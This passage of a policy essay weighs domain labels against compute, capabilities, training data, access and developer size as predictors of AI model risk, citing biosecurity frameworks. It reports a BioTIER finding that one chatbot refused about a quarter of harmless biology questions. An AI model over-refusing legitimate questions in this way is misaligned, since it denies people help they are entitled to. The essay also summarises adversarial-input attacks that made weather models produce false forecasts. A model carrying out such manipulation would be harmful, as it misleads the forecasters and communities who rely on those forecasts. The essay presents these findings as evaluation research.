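The newer version of Aurora has reduced the original's cyclone track errors by about a third at five days. Track error measures where a storm goes, not how strong it becomes, so this improvement doesn't settle how risky the model is. A town that prepares for the wrong strength of hurricane could suffer badly even if the forecast of its path was perfect.

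Somebody could also tamper with a forecast. In the security test by Imgrund and colleagues, slightly altered observations caused GenCast to give false alarms of extreme weather and miss real events. In one case, the altered forecast showed Hurricane Katrina missing New Orleans. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that small changes to the inputs could manipulate AI forecasts. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) warns that its methods for studying these models could be used to distort operational forecasts.

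These are laboratory tests, and a real attacker would need to get altered data into a weather service, which is much harder than downloading a model. But open weights make the attack easier, and developers published them partly because they thought weather models raised no security concerns. The label may therefore have contributed to the risk.

The danger from a weather model depends on how forecasters use it and whether they can trust their data. Imgrund and colleagues therefore recommend delaying large-scale use of AI forecasts unless the data sources are fully trustworthy. This danger does not by itself mean that developers should have to run misuse checks before releasing a weather model.

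Published safety evaluations are limited. The model card for Microsoft's *Aurora* reports tests of accuracy, including in extreme heat, extreme cold and rare storms, but none for misuse. It also warns people not to plan operations directly from the output. The security tests by Imgrund and colleagues and by Arif and colleagues covered tampering, but not whether someone could adapt a weather model for another harmful purpose.

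The case for low misuse risk therefore rests mostly on the models' inputs and outputs. This argument is strong for the released versions of Aurora, because anyone can check that the listed outputs include temperatures and wind speeds. It is weaker for versions adapted by others, because their outputs may be different.

### Where "climate" stops being a narrow label

Unlike "weather", which describes what a model predicts, "climate" often describes what its developer hopes to achieve. Some ways of limiting climate change have nothing to do with forecasting. Chemists use AI to look for better catalysts and for materials that store energy or capture carbon dioxide, and biologists use it to design enzymes for cleaner industrial processes.

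An enzyme is a protein, so a model that designs enzymes is a protein-engineering model even if its developer calls it climate technology. Protein engineering is the category with the most red tools in RAND Europe's index, according to Manlangit and colleagues. A model that proposes molecules for a cleaner factory may also work much like one that proposes molecules for a new drug.

Many of these models are probably harmless. A model that only ranks battery materials by how much energy they store may contain no information about how a substance affects the body. But a regulator would have to examine the model to find that out, because the label "climate" also covers models that can predict toxicity. RAND Europe's index doesn't give a separate rate for tools with a climate purpose.

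A large number of harmless weather models could also make the whole label look safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator exempts 1,000 climate models. Of these, 900 forecast the weather, and none of them is hazardous. The other 100 design molecules and enzymes, and 5 of them are hazardous. The hazard rate is 0.5% for the whole label, half the rate in the earlier medical example, but 5% among the models that design molecules and enzymes.

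If developers then built another 1,000 weather models, the overall rate would fall to 0.25%, but the same five hazardous models would still be exempt. An exemption limited to models that only forecast physical conditions, such as weather, air quality or waves, would cover all the weather models but none of those five.

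## How other predictors of risk compare with the domain label

Regulators can't test every model thoroughly, so they need a way to choose which ones to examine. A domain label may be a weak predictor of risk and still be the best one available. The main alternatives are training compute, specific capabilities, the type of training data, the form of access and the size of the developer.

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) suggests judging a predictor by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to game, how easily developers can tell whether a rule covers them, and how well it keeps up with new technology. A domain label takes almost no effort to assign and is available before training starts, but it is easy to game and, at least within biology, tracks risk poorly.

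| Predictor | What it measures | When it can be known | What it misses | What it wrongly catches | Cost to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain label | The field or purpose the developer states | Before training | Hazardous models with a good purpose | Harmless models in a suspect field | Almost none |
| Training compute | The scale of training | Before training, as an estimate | Small specialised models | Large harmless models | Low, apart from disputes over what to count |
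| Capabilities | What the model can do | Predicted before training, tested afterwards | Dangers nobody thought to test for | Models that pass a test but add little in practice | High |
| Training data | What the model learns from | Before training | Models that users later retrain | Harmless models that need sensitive data | Low for the developer, higher for an outside checker |
| Form of access | Who can use and modify the model | When the developer plans the release | Theft, and misuse by approved users | Harmless open models | Low to observe, higher to manage |
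| Developer size | Revenue or spending | At any time | Universities and small companies | Harmless models from large companies | Low |

### Training compute

Arnold and Bernardo favour compute as a first filter for general-purpose models because it correlates strongly with advanced capabilities and is hard to evade. They acknowledge some exceptions among specialised models, and biological models are probably the most important of these.

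A threshold set for language models can miss biological models partly because developers have less high-quality biological data to train on. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies report, notes that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

The other reason is that most of a chatbot's training is unrelated to biology, while a biological model is trained only on biology. The same amount of compute can therefore produce much more biological ability in the biological model.

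President Biden's revoked order dealt with this by setting a lower threshold for biological models, and developers have since built genome models that exceed it. But the lower threshold still depends on a domain label, and it would probably miss some of the narrow tools that predicted the effects of viral mutations better than Evo 2 did. Training an existing model further on a small, sensitive dataset could also change its capabilities with hardly any additional compute.

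Using the lower threshold for every field would catch far too many models, including large weather models. Even the 10^26 threshold is becoming less selective. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration adopted it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have crossed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

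Compute also has problems as a measure of language models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Such models also use compute to "think" before they answer, which a measure of training compute leaves out. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the compute developers use for failed training runs or to generate artificial training data.

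Despite these faults, compute is a reasonable indicator of broad ability, which matters for loss of control, but a poor indicator of whether a specialised model could contribute to biological misuse.

### Specific capabilities

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to assess its hazard, but someone must choose which abilities to test. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) starts with the kinds of laboratory experiment that American policy had already singled out for risk assessment. For each kind, it describes what an AI model would need to do to produce a similar result.

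Their list covers 13 kinds of experiment. Nine involve research that someone could misapply to threaten public health, and four involve pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They would test for pandemic-related abilities first, because those could do the most harm. In May 2025 they judged that scientists had fully demonstrated and validated only one of the listed AI abilities.

Pannu and colleagues prefer this approach to a list of dangerous pathogens. A list gives developers a clear rule, but it can go out of date and give people false confidence about anything it leaves out. Biotechnology also lets researchers combine parts of different organisms, so a dangerous trait may matter more than the species it came from. These are also good reasons to be wary of domain labels, which are even less specific than a list.

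RAND's risk-scoring tool, published in February 2026, focuses on five properties of viruses, including the range of hosts they can infect. ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) describes two scales, one for how severe the result of modifying a virus could be and one for the technical ability a person would need to make the modification.

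Including the user's ability makes the score a better measure of risk than a test of the model alone, but somebody has to revise the scores as AI agents improve. The tool's scope is also too narrow to have covered the drug-discovery model from the 2022 demonstration, whereas Pannu and colleagues' list includes the design of toxic molecules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to laws that apply only to models with dangerous properties, because such laws give developers a reason not to look for those properties. They also think a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, when some of the dangers may first appear.

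Their second objection is weaker for specialised models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that developers build many biological models for a particular task, so they know before training what each model is supposed to do. A reviewer can assume that it will work as intended. This is less helpful for broad models such as Evo 2, which can turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. The incentive not to look is a problem for both kinds, and regulators could reduce it by using something the developer can't avoid knowing, such as the training data, to choose which models to test.

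Capability tests are also hard to run. A convincing test of a biological design may require dangerous laboratory work, so the US government has asked researchers to develop tests that use harmless substitutes. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

### Training data

Developers know a model's training data before training begins, and changing it then takes far fewer resources than repairing the finished model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data, based on how much each type of data is likely to add to a model's dangerous abilities. Each higher level would have stricter access controls. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar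 conference on genetic engineering.

The proposed controls would be narrow. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the main concern behind the proposal is data that connect a virus's genes to how it behaves in the real world. A model trained only on harmless proteins would be unaffected, even though it has the same "biology" label as one trained on the most sensitive data.

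Tests of Evo 2 provide some evidence that this predictor works, at least until users retrain the model. Data controls work best for new data, because nobody can take back a dataset that people have already downloaded.

Leaving the most dangerous examples out of a model's training data may not always make the model safe. The model in the 2022 demonstration generated known chemical weapons that were not in its training data. That model worked with small molecules, so the result may not apply to viruses, but it is a reason to test a model even if its data look safe.

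Some harmless models, such as tools that help choose a vaccine, may need sensitive data. In an outbreak, scientists need to share data about a new virus quickly, which may be when the data are most sensitive. Any system of controls would therefore need an emergency exception that works within hours or days.

### Form of access

Access determines how many people could exploit a hazard, but it doesn't show whether a hazard exists. RAND Europe's survey found no correlation between a tool's openness and its potential for misuse, so a rule that treated every open model as dangerous would mostly burden harmless academic work.

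Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, therefore combine access with an assessment of the model. Their framework, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has four risk levels, each with different rules for who can download the full model:

- **Level 1:** anyone.
- **Level 2:** people with a verified email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group.
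- **Level 3:** people who also have a reason to use the tool. The developer might check their identity documents and look for publications or other links to science.
- **Level 4:** people with a specific project that needs the tool. The developer might check grant documents or contact a colleague.

If the developer offers the model only through an online service and monitors its use, the checks for levels 2 to 4 drop by one level. For example, anyone could then use a level 2 model.

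Carter and Butchello give an example for each of the four levels, and a developer could plausibly label all four examples "medicine". A model that predicts whether proteins interact is at level 1, and a broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in a laboratory is at level 2. A tool that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy is at level 3. Level 4 includes a model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data.

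Online access can also help honest users, who no longer need a powerful computer or the skill to install the software. But someone has to pay for hosting, legal advice and staff to check applicants, which is difficult for a university group whose members leave every few years. Many journals also require authors to release their tools openly.

The checks could also be unfair. Scientists at famous universities can easily prove they are legitimate, but those at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in the Global South, may struggle to do so. One person interviewed for the project said some scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

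Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, and on similar checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers. This is good evidence that the checks are practical, at least at the lower levels, but it doesn't show how many malicious users they would stop.

RAND's August 2026 report on AI-enabled biological weapons also recommends protecting sensitive tools and data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, is more concerned about open tools from universities than about tools from drug companies, which already keep much of their work private.

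### The size of the developer

Anthropic (2026) proposes that the US government regulate developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and hire independent evaluators. The rules would presumably cover Anthropic, so it has a commercial interest in where the thresholds are set.

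Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more generally for regulating companies instead of models. The largest developers change less often than their products, and a company's annual spending is easier to track than the technical details of each model. A rule for companies can also address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of trade secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Their example threshold is $1 billion a year in spending on advanced, broadly capable AI.

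A threshold based on developer size is a sensible way to regulate the handful of companies at the frontier. But the company in the 2022 demonstration was small, and universities make most of the models in Epoch AI's biology database. The threshold would exempt nearly all of these models, including the most hazardous.

Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It also wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Screening applies to a dangerous design whether it came from a large company's model, a model on a student's laptop or no AI, so it doesn't rely on predicting which models are risky.

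Size and compute are most useful for predicting loss of control, while capabilities and data are better for predicting deliberate misuse. None of the five predicts accidents well, since accidents depend more on how people use a model. For example, a small, simple program that recommends drug doses could hurt many patients.

### The cost of checking too much

Scientists have good reasons to object to broad rules. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* warns that reviewing too many harmless models would slow useful research. If reviews are slow or inconsistent, developers may also move their work to places with weaker oversight, which could increase overall risk.

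Chatbot developers face a similar trade-off. *BioTIER*, a set of 542 test questions written by 15 experts, is meant to separate the small dangerous part of biology from the rest.

The experts put 249 questions in a high-risk set that chatbots should refuse to answer for nearly everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which chatbots should discuss with verified scientists but not with the general public. The remaining 144 are harmless, and chatbots should always answer them. This set deliberately includes questions that sound alarming but ask only for general or widely known information.

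The researchers tested 52 models, mostly in the spring of 2026. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the questions in the first two sets. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of the dangerous questions, answered only 76.3%. It refused about 34 of the 144 harmless questions. Most of these were close to the boundary, so the model would probably refuse a much smaller share of ordinary biology questions.

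Safeguards can improve without making a chatbot less useful. Between May and July, the share of the risky questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 15 percentage points fewer risky questions over the same period, so these results can become outdated within weeks.

Every question in BioTIER is about biology, yet experts could agree on which ones chatbots should answer. This supports making the dangerous category narrow, whether a regulator is classifying questions, data or models. BioTIER doesn't measure how much a chatbot's answers would help an attacker or whether a persistent user could get past a refusal, and it can't test a protein model that doesn't answer questions.

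### Using the label as a first filter

A label could also prompt a quick check instead of an exemption. The check might take a few minutes and cover what data the model learns from, what it produces and who will be able to download it. Most developers would then have nothing more to do, and reviewers would examine the remaining models thoroughly.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 medical models are hazardous, and that the quick check flags 9 of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would fully review about 59 models instead of 1,000 and miss one hazardous model, whereas exempting medical models from review would miss all ten. If a quick check costs 2% as much as a full review, the whole process would cost about as much as 79 full reviews. If the quick check found only half of the hazardous models, it would miss five.

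*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes a similar system. Before training a biological model, developers would check whether they can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous ability, and whether its data fall into Biosecurity Data Levels 1 to 4. If either is true, reviewers would weigh the model's risks and benefits and recommend precautions. The process would be voluntary at first and, if it proved useful, would become mandatory for models that could contribute to a pandemic. The paper also suggests a free "quick scan" tool, like one that already exists for laboratory research.

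The questions would need careful wording. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on tools that help people design or engineer biology and largely sets aside those for harmless classification or interpretation. That distinction is useful, but a quick check shouldn't pass every model that only makes predictions, because several tools rated red in RAND Europe's survey predict how pathogens may change.

Developers would also be judging their own work, and a professor who flags a model may delay the project or put its funding at risk. Even without that incentive, the developers in the 2022 demonstration might honestly have answered that they expected no danger. Questions about a model's data and outputs are harder to get wrong than a question about its danger, and a funder could ask them before paying for the project. Regulators could also audit a random sample of the models that passed.

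There is little evidence so far that this kind of screening works. The paper calls these reviews "nascent" and recommends testing them on real and historical cases. Reviews of laboratory research are a useful precedent, but experts often disagree about what counts as a reasonably foreseeable danger, and a model's abilities are even harder to predict than an experiment's results. RAND Europe's survey shows that experts can sort tools with a detailed scoring system, but that takes much more work than a short questionnaire.

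Testing the quick check would take fairly little effort. Researchers could give it to the developers of the 57 tools in that survey, without telling them the scores, and count how many of the 13 red tools it flagged. Even if it flagged all 13, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence, because the sample is so small.

Regulators could start using the check before they have better evidence, as long as passing it doesn't permanently exempt a model. Arnold and Bernardo point out that exemptions can be temporary and can depend on evidence or a regulator's approval. After passing, a weather model might need another check only if its developer changed what it produces, while a protein model might need one whenever its developer added pathogen data or released the weights.
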